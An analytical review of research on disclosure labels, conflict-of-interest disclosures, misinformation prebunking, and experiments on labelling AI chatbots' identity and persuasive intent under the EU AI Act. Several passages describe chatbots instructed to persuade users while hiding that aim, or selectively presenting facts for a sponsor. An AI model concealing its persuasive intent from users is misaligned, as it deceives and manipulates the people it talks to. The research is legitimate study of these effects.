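*Disclosing Brand Placements in Movies* reports that labels could reduce persuasion, depending on the type of label and how absorbed viewers were in the film. Later, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend and colleagues, 2020) found that labels on average make people more likely to recognise advertising and less favourable towards the brand.

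A label sometimes helps the advertiser, and an average can hide this. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, studied a blog post that gave tips for making a small flat look bigger and praised a website for finding flats. According to *The paradox of disclosure*, Sah's 2023 review of her own research, readers who saw a bold notice saying that the website had paid the blogger were more likely than other readers to say they would share the post, click on the link and take the blogger's advice. This was because they took the sponsorship as a sign of expertise. Fewer than half of those who saw the notice remembered it.

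When the researchers asked readers to write down their thoughts about the notice, the notice no longer made the post more persuasive, but often it didn't make the post less persuasive either.

Sah found a similar pattern among surgeons who admitted to favouring surgery. In more than 250 recorded consultations about prostate cancer, 71 per cent of patients whose surgeon disclosed this bias later chose surgery, compared with 26 per cent of other patients. In a randomised experiment, about 450 men watched a video of an actor playing a surgeon. Of those who heard the disclosure, 74 per cent chose surgery, compared with 65 per cent of the others. The much smaller gap suggests that the surgeons who disclosed a bias in the recorded consultations, or their patients, differed from the rest in other ways, although the gap may also be smaller because a video influences people less than a real consultation.

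In an experiment with just over 1,900 patients at the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital in the United States, Sah and her colleagues avoided most of the known mistakes. The hospital, rather than the doctor, posted patients a letter before their appointments disclosing any financial relationship of $20,000 or more between the doctor and industry. Afterwards, 57 per cent were aware of their doctor's financial interest, but neither trust nor missed or cancelled appointments differed significantly between patients who received the letter and those who did not. Only 6 per cent of those who remembered the letter said it had affected their opinion of the doctor. Some may have reasonably decided that the payments didn't matter, but Sah suspects that patients also wanted to keep trusting a doctor who would be hard to replace.

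### When disclosure makes the advice worse

Most studies of labels keep the message the same, but a human adviser who has to disclose a conflict of interest can change her advice in response. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested the effects of disclosure when advisers could change their advice. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the detailed results.

The experiment involved 147 students and six jars of coins, each worth between $10 and $30. Advisers, who knew this range, examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value for another student, the estimator. The estimator saw the jar for about ten seconds from a metre away and then guessed its value. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. Half of this second group had their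 incentive disclosed in large bold type directly below their advice.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, hidden | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
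| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4. Estimators distrusted the disclosed advice somewhat more, but their guesses were only about $2.50 further from the advice than when the conflict was hidden, and this difference could have been chance. Their errors were larger and their earnings lower, although the drop in earnings just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

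Students tended to underestimate the value of the jars, so inflated advice pushed their guesses in the right direction, and a hidden conflict did not make those guesses less accurate on average. Cain and colleagues therefore also measured errors against what the advisers without a conflict privately thought the jars were worth. Disclosure made the guesses less accurate on both measures. On the second, the average error was $3.41 without a conflict, $4.52 with a hidden one and $6.20 with a disclosed one.

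Cain and his colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect people to discount it, which is called strategic exaggeration. They may also feel less guilty about misleading people who have had a warning, which is called moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* and concluded that strategic exaggeration and moral licensing can lead advisers to give more biased advice.

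A follow-up in Cain's dissertation used house prices, which students could judge better than jars of coins. It had 261 participants. Each adviser worked with the same estimator for four rounds and wrote any disclosure by hand. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000. Estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly this time, but it was also inflated by about $19,000 more than the advice from advisers with a hidden conflict.

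People might struggle to discount advice even if disclosure did not change the adviser's behaviour. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up (or down). Others read that it was random, or that its source "may have been" trying to influence them. The suggestions strongly affected their answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. The experiment could have missed a moderate benefit because each group had so few students, but it does not support the idea that a clear statement of intent is enough to make people discount advice.

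#### The dispute over perverse effects

Later experiments found that disclosure could improve advice. Cain and Banker (2020) discuss the main ones in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* Koch and Schmidt found less bias when advisers could build a reputation and the people they advised received feedback. Church and Kuang found less bias when those people could punish bad advice. Sah found that disclosure reminded advisers of their professional norms, which improved their advice where those norms put clients first and worsened it where the norms favoured profit.

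Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt, for example, told advisers that the true value lay within a very narrow range, and many recommended values outside it. Feedback then often revealed that they had lied. By contrast, a doctor who prescribes a sponsor's drug may sincerely believe that it is the best choice, and a patient usually can't prove otherwise.

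Cain is defending his own earlier work here, but the objection is a good one. It also implies that the effect of disclosure depends on the setting, so neither the coin-jar result nor the results that contradict it apply everywhere. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

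A chatbot that selects true facts to support a sponsor is closer to Cain's setting than to Koch and Schmidt's, because users would find it hard to catch it lying. If sales fell after a disclosure label appeared, the company behind the chatbot could also respond much as the advisers did, by instructing it to push harder. An experiment that adds a label but leaves the chatbot unchanged would not measure that response.

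### Trusting an adviser less and obeying him more

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited 240 people in Pittsburgh and paired them as advisers and choosers. Each chooser saw a full list of the prizes in two lotteries and had to pick one. In a pilot study, 98 per cent of people had preferred lottery A. Some advisers would receive a prize only if the chooser picked B, and most of them recommended B.

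The share of choosers who picked B rose from 42 per cent when these advisers hid their interest to 76 per cent when they disclosed it. Yet after disclosure, choosers trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice. They also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more uncomfortable about turning him down. The researchers call this the panhandler effect, because the disclosure works like a request for a favour.

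Sah describes a similar result from a ferry between Long Island and Connecticut. A man offered more than 250 passengers a choice between $5 for completing a survey and a lottery that paid less on average. When he made no recommendation, 8 per cent chose the lottery, compared with 20 per cent when he recommended it. When he added that he would get a bonus if they chose it, 42 per cent did, although they trusted him less. Some passengers said they had not wanted to imply that he was biased.

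These people complied without being convinced, so a survey of their opinions would have missed the effect. In further lottery experiments, compliance fell from 84 to 52 per cent when a third party, rather than the adviser, disclosed the conflict of interest. It fell from 88 to 50 per cent when choosers could change their minds after the adviser had left.

The pressure is probably weaker with a chatbot, because nobody watches the user decide and she can close the window without offending anyone. But it could return if the chatbot presents itself as a friend or says that a purchase would support a small business.

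### Showing people that they are vulnerable

People may understand a warning and still believe it applies only to others. Psychologists call this the illusion of invulnerability. Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues tried to remove it in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002). They taught students to distinguish advertisements that used experts on the product from those that used people who only looked like authorities.

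The training made advertisements with false authorities less persuasive and those with real authorities more persuasive, so it taught discernment rather than general distrust. In a second study, the effect carried over to new advertisements and lasted beyond the laboratory session. In the third, the training produced the most resistance when the researchers first showed students that a misleading advertisement had fooled them. A lesson that covers only other people's mistakes may therefore leave out the most useful part.

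Personal relevance also mattered in research on microtargeting, which means tailoring advertisements to individuals. Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, showed women ten advertisements for beauty products. Five were designed for extraverts, with slogans such as "Love the spotlight", and five for introverts. The women had to say which ones targeted their own personality, so guessing would be right about half the time.

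In the first experiment, with 284 women, those who had just completed a short extraversion questionnaire and seen their score were right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for those who had completed an unrelated questionnaire. A second experiment, with 544 participants, tested the parts of the exercise separately. Participants who completed the questionnaire without seeing a score were right 83 per cent of the time. Those who only read a description of extraversion were right 72 per cent of the time, about the same as those who read an irrelevant description. To improve, people had to think about how extraverted they were themselves, not just learn which trait advertisers were targeting.

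The experiments measured only detection, and the instructions told participants to look for targeting.

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, compared political advertisements that matched people's personalities with ones that did not, and showed some of the advertisements with a pop-up warning. In three studies with 666, 432 and 669 people, participants found the matched advertisements more persuasive, and the warning made no meaningful difference. Because the studies are large, they are better evidence that the warning failed than a null result from a hundred students would be.

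The two sets of results are compatible because Carrella and colleagues tested a warning, while Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues tested a self-reflection exercise. Neither tested whether better detection makes people harder to persuade. It might when people object to how an advertiser obtained their data. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues cite earlier research in which advertisements became less effective after people learned that the targeting relied on practices they considered unacceptable, such as using information from outside the platform.

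## Experiments on teaching people to spot misinformation techniques

Sagarin and colleagues taught students to recognise one tactic, the false authority, in advertisements for any product. Misinformation researchers have since taught more tactics to far more people, an approach they call prebunking. *A Practical Guide to Prebunking Misinformation*, by the University of Cambridge, BBC Media Action and Jigsaw (a unit of Google), presents it as a way to build people's resilience to misleading content before they come across it. Researchers still disagree about whether prebunking makes people better judges of what they read or only more suspicious.

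### From refuting arguments to teaching techniques

McGuire's inoculation, like most later versions, prepared people for arguments on a particular topic. In 2010, Banas and Rains pooled about 50 years of inoculation research and found that inoculated people resisted a persuasive attack better than untreated people, by an average of d = 0.43. Wood and Quinn found a similar effect for forewarning, 0.38, but the two figures come from different experiments, so comparing them doesn't show how much a refutation adds to a warning.

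Preparing people for a specific argument has a drawback, which is that someone has to know the argument well enough to refute it in advance. Technique-based training avoids this. For example, a lesson on fake experts might show an invented dentist endorsing a mattress, in the hope that viewers will later be wary of an invented epidemiologist. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, count training as inoculation only if it includes a weakened example of the manipulation, so a list of tips for checking sources would not qualify.

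#### Playing the villain

The best-known training of this kind is Bad News, a free browser game that Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019) introduced in *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*. Players run a fake news business and try to attract as many followers as possible. They see posts that look like tweets and choose what to publish. Two meters show their follower count and credibility, and they lose if their credibility falls to zero. The game rewards players for misleading people and nudges them towards doing so if they try to behave responsibly.

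She earns a badge for each of six techniques:

- impersonating a person or organisation with a fake account
- using emotional language
- setting groups against each other
- spreading conspiracy theories
- discrediting opponents instead of answering them
- trolling, or provoking people to get attention and outrage

One game takes about 15 minutes, and people have played it more than a million times. Another, Go Viral!, is about COVID-19 misinformation and covers three techniques in about five minutes.

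Videos require less of people. In 2022, Roozenbeek and colleagues made five short videos on emotional language, incoherent arguments, false choices, scapegoating and personal attacks. Each explains a technique with a harmless example. The video on false choices uses a scene from a Star Wars film in which Anakin Skywalker tells Obi-Wan Kenobi that anyone who isn't with him is his enemy. Viewers can see the flaw in his reasoning without reconsidering their politics.

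### Tests on YouTube and Instagram

Roozenbeek and colleagues tested their videos by running them as YouTube advertisements for people who watched US political news. Within a day, they asked some of these people, and a randomly chosen group who had not seen the videos, to name the technique used in an example. Viewers recognised the technique about 5 to 10 per cent more often. The gain is small, but it came from a short advertisement that people saw during an ordinary day. Google has since shown these and similar videos to hundreds of millions of people.

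A later test on Instagram found a much larger gain. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) showed 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second video that warned about emotional manipulation, using the made-up headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as an example. One to ten days later, Instagram showed some users another headline and a single two-choice question about manipulation.

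Of 403 users who had watched the video, 59.6 per cent answered correctly, compared with 38.2 per cent of 403 users who had not. The difference was 21.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 14.6 to 28.0). The researchers asked again five months later, probably reaching different people, and the difference was 22.2 points.

I doubt that the video alone produced a gain this large. The video group included only users who watched at least half of the video, about 12 per cent of those it reached. The comparison group consisted of users born in April, July or October, whom the researchers kept from seeing the video, whether or not they would have watched it. The test therefore compared people who chose to watch an advertisement about manipulation with young Instagram users in general. The poll's response rate also differed, at 0.85 per cent in the video group and 0.34 per cent in the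 comparison group.

The comparison group's score is also odd, because it was below the 50 per cent that guessing would have given. Van der Linden and colleagues conclude that young people are poor at recognising manipulation, but careless tapping could also explain the score. The correct answer always appeared on the left, so users who tapped on the right without reading would have pulled the score below 50 per cent. People who had watched the video may have been less careless. The YouTube test, which used random assignment and found a smaller gain, is the better guide to the effect of a short video.

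#### A quiz is not an argument

Both field tests used a quiz to measure whether people could recognise a technique when asked to look for it, but didn't measure whether they could resist it. Van der Linden and colleagues accept that identification is only a first step, but point out that in laboratory studies, people who got better at identifying techniques also rated misleading posts as less reliable.

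Ratings of reliability are closer to what matters, but they don't show how people will behave. A 2023 meta-analysis of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* by Lu, Hu and colleagues, found that inoculated people considered misinformation less credible (d = −0.36) but were not detectably less willing to share it. The older research that Banas and Rains pooled measured whether an attack changed people's attitudes. In the tests of Bad News, players rated headlines, which doesn't show whether a headline changed anyone's mind about its subject.

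### Better judgment or more suspicion

Lessons on manipulation could make people better at telling misleading headlines from accurate ones, or just make them flag more headlines of both kinds. A test that contains only misleading headlines can't distinguish these effects, because people would flag more of them in either case.

Suppose that before training, people flag 70 per cent of misleading items and 30 per cent of sound ones. After training, they flag 80 per cent of the misleading items but also 42 per cent of the sound ones.

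Signal detection theory separates the two explanations. It assumes that a reader finds every item suspicious to some degree and flags those that pass her threshold. Misleading items seem more suspicious on average, but their range of suspicion overlaps with that of items that aren't misleading. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for each kind, the percentages of each kind flagged show where the threshold lies.

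Before training, 70 per cent of misleading items are above the threshold, so the threshold is 0.52 standard deviations below the average misleading item. 30 per cent of sound items are above it, so it is also 0.52 standard deviations above the average sound item. The two averages are therefore 1.05 standard deviations apart (0.524 + 0.524, before rounding). This distance, called sensitivity or d-prime, measures discernment.

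After training, the reader's threshold for flagging an item is 0.84 standard deviations below the average misleading item and 0.20 above the average sound one, so the two averages are 1.04 apart. She tells the two kinds apart no better than before. Her threshold has dropped by about a third of a standard deviation, so she needs less suspicion to flag an item.

| | Misleading items flagged | Sound items flagged | d-prime |
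|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 30% | 1.05 |
| After training that only raises suspicion | 80% | 42% | 1.04 |
| After training that improves discernment | 80% | 30% | 1.37 |

The harm from a lower threshold for flagging items depends on how much misleading content people see. Suppose a feed has 10 misleading items and 90 sound ones, and a reader flags 7 misleading and 27 sound items before training. With her lower threshold after training, she flags 8 misleading and about 38 sound items, so she catches one more misleading item but wrongly distrusts about 11 more sound ones.

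#### The case against the games

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied this kind of analysis to five earlier papers, four on Bad News and one on Go Viral!. Participants had rated true and fake news items before and after playing. Instead of d-prime, they used a measure that does not assume bell curves. It can be read as the chance that a person rates a random true item as more reliable than a random fake one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

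In an experiment by Basol and colleagues, this measure of discernment rose from 0.73 to 0.75 among people who played Bad News and from 0.70 to 0.71 among people who played Tetris. Neither change was statistically significant, but the Bad News players became clearly more inclined to call items fake (d = 0.47). Basol and colleagues collected ratings of true items but left them out of their paper. In an experiment by Maertens and colleagues, discernment stayed at 0.88, while the shift towards calling items fake was very large (d = 1.40).

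Two results are weaker evidence for the games than they first appear. Among the 13,564 players in Roozenbeek and van der Linden's original study, discernment rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but the study had no control group. Its two true items were also major news stories that players already rated near the top of the scale, while the researchers had invented the three fake ones. In one study of Go Viral!, discernment rose by 0.03 among players and 0.02 in the control group, so most of the players' gain probably came from rating news twice.

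*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four repeats of Basol and colleagues' experiment, each run by a different team of students in Canada and using more true tweets. Across 353 participants, playing Bad News reduced belief in false tweets by d = 0.58 and in true tweets by d = 0.51, and did not change participants' ability to tell the two apart.

An earlier experiment with 1,002 people in India found a substantial improvement in discernment after they played the Bad News game (d = 0.45). All participants saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, in the same order, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants and reversed the order of the sets for half of them. They found no significant change in discernment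 and no overall rise in suspicion, although suspicion did rise among participants who saw the sets in the original order.

#### The replies

Leder and colleagues, including Roozenbeek and van der Linden, accepted that the game might make players too sceptical of real news and tried to fix this problem. In two laboratory experiments with 191 and 321 people, some participants rated headlines after playing, named the technique in each, and learned whether they had been right. Others played without this feedback. A week later, those who had received feedback were better than the others at judging both real news and misinformation.

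The researchers also added such exercises to the public versions of two games. The gain was small and came mostly from players judging real news more accurately, as one would hope if feedback reduces excessive suspicion. In the largest test, with 2,558 players, discernment changed by d = 0.06 with feedback and −0.05 without it, according to Seabrooke and colleagues. The researchers compared different periods, so they could not assign players at random.

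In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2025), Simchon, Zipori and colleagues reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious in general, which contradicts Modirrousta-Galian and Higham.

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford admires the analysis and says it moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works. He hesitates because all 33 experiments were the research group's own. If they shared a flaw, such as fake headlines with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, pooling them would not remove it. His worry is fair, and it is more serious because independent experiments by Graham and Seabrooke found no improvement.

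Another meta-analysis seems to support the critics, but it is weaker evidence than its size suggests. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* covers 30 experiments and 30,530 people, and concludes that inoculation made people quicker to call information false without making them better at telling true from false. Most of those people were in control groups or received something else, such as media literacy lessons. According to its *Supporting Information*, 729 people received inoculation in the main analysis and 2,711 in the extended one. The meta-analysis also found that paying people for correct answers did make them better at telling true from false. Some mistakes may therefore come from a lack of effort rather than a lack of skill, and a lesson on techniques won't necessarily make people try harder.

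#### What could reconcile the results

A small but real improvement would explain most of these results. Seabrooke and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of d = 0.30, and Graham and colleagues' experiment was not much more sensitive. Both could easily miss an effect of 0.1 that would be clear in a pool of 37,025. In the earlier tests of Bad News that Seabrooke and colleagues list, nearly all the changes in players' discernment are positive but no larger than 0.2. Some control groups also improved slightly, so the effect of the game itself is probably even smaller.

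Inoculation does not always make people distrust sound content. Lu and colleagues found that it made real information seem slightly more credible (d = 0.20). In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an accuracy-focused inoculation made people slightly better at judging false statements in favour of delaying climate action (an effect of 0.11), but did not meaningfully change their judgments of true statements on either side.

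The disagreement is also partly about what the training is for. Bad News teaches players to recognise manipulation, while its critics measure whether players can tell true news from false. These are different skills, since a false headline can be calm and well written and a true one frightening. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that emotional content is not necessarily misleading, but argue that a communicator can always present the same content without exploiting emotions. They also cite an experiment by Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) in which inoculation improved people's judgments of accuracy only when combined with a prompt to think about accuracy. This makes sense if spotting a technique and asking whether a claim is true are separate habits.

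The video and feedback versions of the training seem like better choices than the original game, though none of them has been shown to improve discernment more than modestly. An increase in how much misinformation people flag does not by itself show that their discernment has improved.

### A chatbot as the trainer

Games and videos treat everyone much the same, while a chatbot can respond to what a particular learner already thinks. In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot called Forty on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Forty inoculates learners against misinformation on a specific topic rather than training them to spot techniques. It first argues the opposing side, for example by disputing that exercise benefits mental health, and then guides the learner in refuting the misconceptions it raised.

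The 61 participants each worked through four topics: exercise, binge drinking, dental hygiene and protecting nature. They talked with Forty about one topic, read an essay supporting the true belief on another, wrote their own refutations of four misconceptions about a third, and had no preparation for the fourth. They then read a persuasive five-paragraph essay that argued against the belief and misused citations. As in McGuire's experiments, they rated their certainty on a 15-point scale.

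| Preparation | Average change in certainty after the attack |
|---|---|
| None | −2.18 |
| Reading a supportive essay | −1.80 |
| Writing refutations | −1.62 |
| Talking with the chatbot | −0.50 |

The chatbot seems to have prevented more than three-quarters of the damage, a statistically significant improvement over no preparation. Its advantages over reading and writing were not statistically significant, but it did beat both when Szabó and colleagues measured each person's results against how far the same person had moved without preparation.

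The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. An overall test found no significant difference among the four conditions. The attack on the belief in exercise was much more damaging than the one on dental hygiene. In a statistical model that accounted for differences between people and between topics, the chatbot's advantage over no preparation shrank to 0.32 points and could easily have been chance (p = 0.39). Szabó and colleagues say their results validate the method, but I see them as a reason to run a larger experiment.

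The test was also fairly easy for the chatbot, because the essay came straight after the training and relied on the same four misconceptions that the training had covered. McGuire's refutations had also worked well under those conditions, but not against new arguments.

Above all, the AI in this experiment, Forty, was a trainer rather than an opponent. It argued against the participants' beliefs only to give them practice, and the goal was for them to win. The real attack on their beliefs came from an essay, which could not reply to their arguments.

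### When the persuader can answer back

Suppose a user who has finished the game Bad News asks a chatbot about rent control, and it tells her that the city must either cap rents or watch families sleep in their cars. She recognises a false choice and says so. Unlike a headline, the chatbot can respond by agreeing that it put the matter too starkly and offering three figures on evictions instead. She objected to the wording, so the conclusion remains, now with better support, and she may trust the chatbot more because it conceded the point.

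She then has to judge the three figures, which use none of the techniques she learned about. The training teaches her which features should make her suspicious. If a misleading figure and a sound one both lack those features, she finds them equally suspicious, and the training doesn't help her tell them apart. She might even become less wary if she has learned to treat the absence of tricks as a sign of honesty, though none of these experiments tested that.

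Greater suspicion would not solve the problem either. In the debater experiments, the AI made roughly 37 claims per conversation. If an honest chatbot made 37 true claims to the reader in the worked example, she would wrongly flag about 11 of them before training and between 15 and 16 afterwards. If the chatbot were dishonest, she would reject more false claims after training, but she would still accept many, and the chatbot could argue again for any claim she rejected.

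## Experiments that disclose a chatbot's identity or its intent to persuade

A chatbot can avoid the manipulative techniques that users learned about before the conversation, but a notice on the chat window applies to whatever the chatbot argues. European law requires an identity label, which tells users only that they are talking to an AI. Researchers have compared these labels with intent disclosures, which tell users that the particular chatbot they are using is trying to persuade them. They have also tested general warnings about AI.

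### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name must design chatbots and similar systems so that people are clearly informed, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. Companies can leave this out if it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", or if the law authorises the system for detecting or investigating crimes.

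The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed several of the Act's deadlines, but the law firm Cobalt notes that the August date for Article 50 still stood. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the only delay under that article concerned a different duty, which requires companies to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start. The Commission also wants companies to interpret the exception for obvious cases narrowly.

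In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) says the chatbot notice should help people make informed decisions about what the system produces, avoid relying on it too much and adjust their trust accordingly. This assumes that people judge an argument differently once they know an AI made it.

The EU's rules for political advertising go further. Regulation 2024/900 has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Under the rules, as set out in a follow-up regulation (European Union, 2025), publishers must state that an advertisement is political, name its sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, identify any election or legislation it concerns, and disclose any targeting. When a campaign uses personal data to choose its audience, the European Union wants people to be told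 enough to understand the logic behind that choice.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, point out that this regulation does not govern AI chatbots and ask what would happen if its approach applied to them. A voter who chats with a campaign's bot learns under Article 50 that it is a bot, and under the advertising approach she would also learn who was behind it. The Commission's guidelines take a step in that direction, since AI agents that carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating should disclose whom they are acting for. But someone who knows the sponsor may still have to guess what the chatbot is meant to make her believe.

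### Identity labels on messages and conversations

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested identity labels on written messages. In July 2024, they showed each of 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They had corrected the messages' factual errors by hand. They told some participants that an expert AI model had generated the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

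Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the participants who saw a label, 92 per cent believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much people's support changed, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it. Support rose 0.11 points more among people who saw the AI label than among people who saw no label (95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). At the lower end of that interval, the label would have reduced the average rise by about 18 per cent, so it could have had a small benefit but probably not a large one.

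The word "expert" may have made the AI label more flattering than a real one would be. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people have strong opinions, so that the messages would have a good chance of persuading them. Older participants reacted about 3 points worse to the AI label than to the human one, but this difference was barely statistically significant after a correction for testing several characteristics.

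A chatbot can tailor its arguments to the user, so people might care more about whom they are talking to. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief they held that experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against it for two rounds. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the AI and the supposed expert.

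Not everyone believed the expert was human. In comments at the end, 45 per cent of the expert group clearly described a human, 21 per cent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The expert group also had a higher dropout rate (47.5 per cent against 42.7). The result stayed the same when the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) did find a difference in a similar experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when people knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 when the researchers introduced the same chatbot as a person, such as a journalist. Participants also saw the AI as less neutral. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of chatbots, especially on health.

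Part of that gap may exist because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which left about 180 in the human-label group. If those 87 had moved only as far as people in the AI-label group, including them would have reduced the gap from about 6 points to about 4. Some difference would probably remain.

Both experiments compared telling people the truth with deceiving them, and neither included a group that talked to the debunking chatbot without any description of it. They therefore show what might happen if a law stopped chatbots from posing as humans, which could matter on sensitive topics, but not what happens when a company adds an AI label to a chatbot that people already recognise as one.

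### Separating identity from intent

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested that situation in an experiment that compared an identity label with an intent disclosure. They recruited 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply. Each participant rated one of 60 policies, chatted about it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra for two to six rounds, and rated it again. The policies came from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, in which AI had been especially persuasive on most of them.

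The chatbot used the most effective instructions from those experiments, which told it to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that aim. The researchers presented the chat as outreach from a campaign for the policy. Participants saw one of three versions:

- The control group saw an ordinary chat window.
- The identity group first saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, explaining that their partner was an AI chatbot and not a person. They had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds. During the chat, banners above and below the messages repeated that it was an AI.
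- The intent group saw the same card with a highlighted addition that began, "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The card named the position the chatbot would argue for, revealed that it had orders to hide its aim, and quoted part of its instructions. The banners also repeated that it wanted to change their opinion.

| What participants saw | People | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
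|---|---|---|
| No notice | 509 | 12.6 points |
| Identity label | 494 | 13.1 points |
| Identity label and intent disclosure | 497 | 6.3 points |

The server running the chatbot had no record of which notice a participant had seen, so the chatbot could not change its approach in response.

#### Showing that a label does almost nothing

Failing to find an effect doesn't show that the effect is small, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an equivalence test on the label's effect. In this kind of test, researchers assume that an effect is at least a certain size and check whether the data rule that out. Before collecting any data, they set limits of 3.7 points in either direction. They then tested whether the label's effect fell between those limits.

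It passed both tests. After adjustment for people's starting opinions, the label increased persuasion by an estimated 0.06 points (90 per cent confidence interval −1.97 to 2.08). This estimate is smaller than the half-point gap in the table partly because the control group started slightly more supportive of the policies and so had less room to move.

The limits were rather wide, since a label that prevented 3.7 points out of 12.6 would be well worth having. But the confidence interval is much narrower, and allows for at most about 2 points of protection, or 16 per cent of the control group's shift.

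#### What changed when people knew the aim

Disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the identity label (95 per cent interval 4.4 to 9.3), and by almost the same amount compared with no notice. This is about half the shift from before to after the chat. Every group had the persuasive conversation, so some of that shift might have happened without it. If so, the disclosure removed more than half of the chatbot's actual effect.

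The researchers estimate that the disclosure helped on all 60 policies, but this is limited evidence of consistency because each policy had only about eight people in each group. To compensate for the small groups, their statistical model pulls the estimates for individual policies towards the overall average, which makes them look more consistent. Better evidence is that the disclosure reduced the shift by 7.6 points in the more persuadable half of the policies and by 6.2 points in the less persuadable half.

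The intent disclosure made people notice persuasion more, think less of the chatbot and be persuaded less, three effects that often don't occur together. Compared with people who saw only the identity label, people who saw the disclosure scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point measure of persuasion knowledge, which covered how aware they were of the attempt and whether they could identify the chatbot's strategies. They also rated the chatbot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale and found the conversation more manipulative. The identity label made no significant difference to any of these measures.

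People who saw the disclosure also reported more counterarguing, by 0.49 points out of seven. Their messages support this, since 15.5 per cent used a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with 7.5 per cent of those who saw only the identity label. Anger did not rise significantly and stayed very low in every group, so there is little sign of the angry pushback that reactance theory describes. The response looks more like the anticipatory counterarguing that Petty and Cacioppo studied. However, the researchers measured these reactions after people had given their final opinions, so those who had not changed their minds may have remembered arguing more than they did.

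The Persuasion Knowledge Model implies that revealing a motive should weaken the effect of facts less than that of flattery or urgency. This chatbot relied on facts, yet the disclosure still halved the change in people's views. People may have judged the facts to be one-sided, as the informed listener in the earlier example does, or they may have given them less thought. Only the first would be good reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show which happened.

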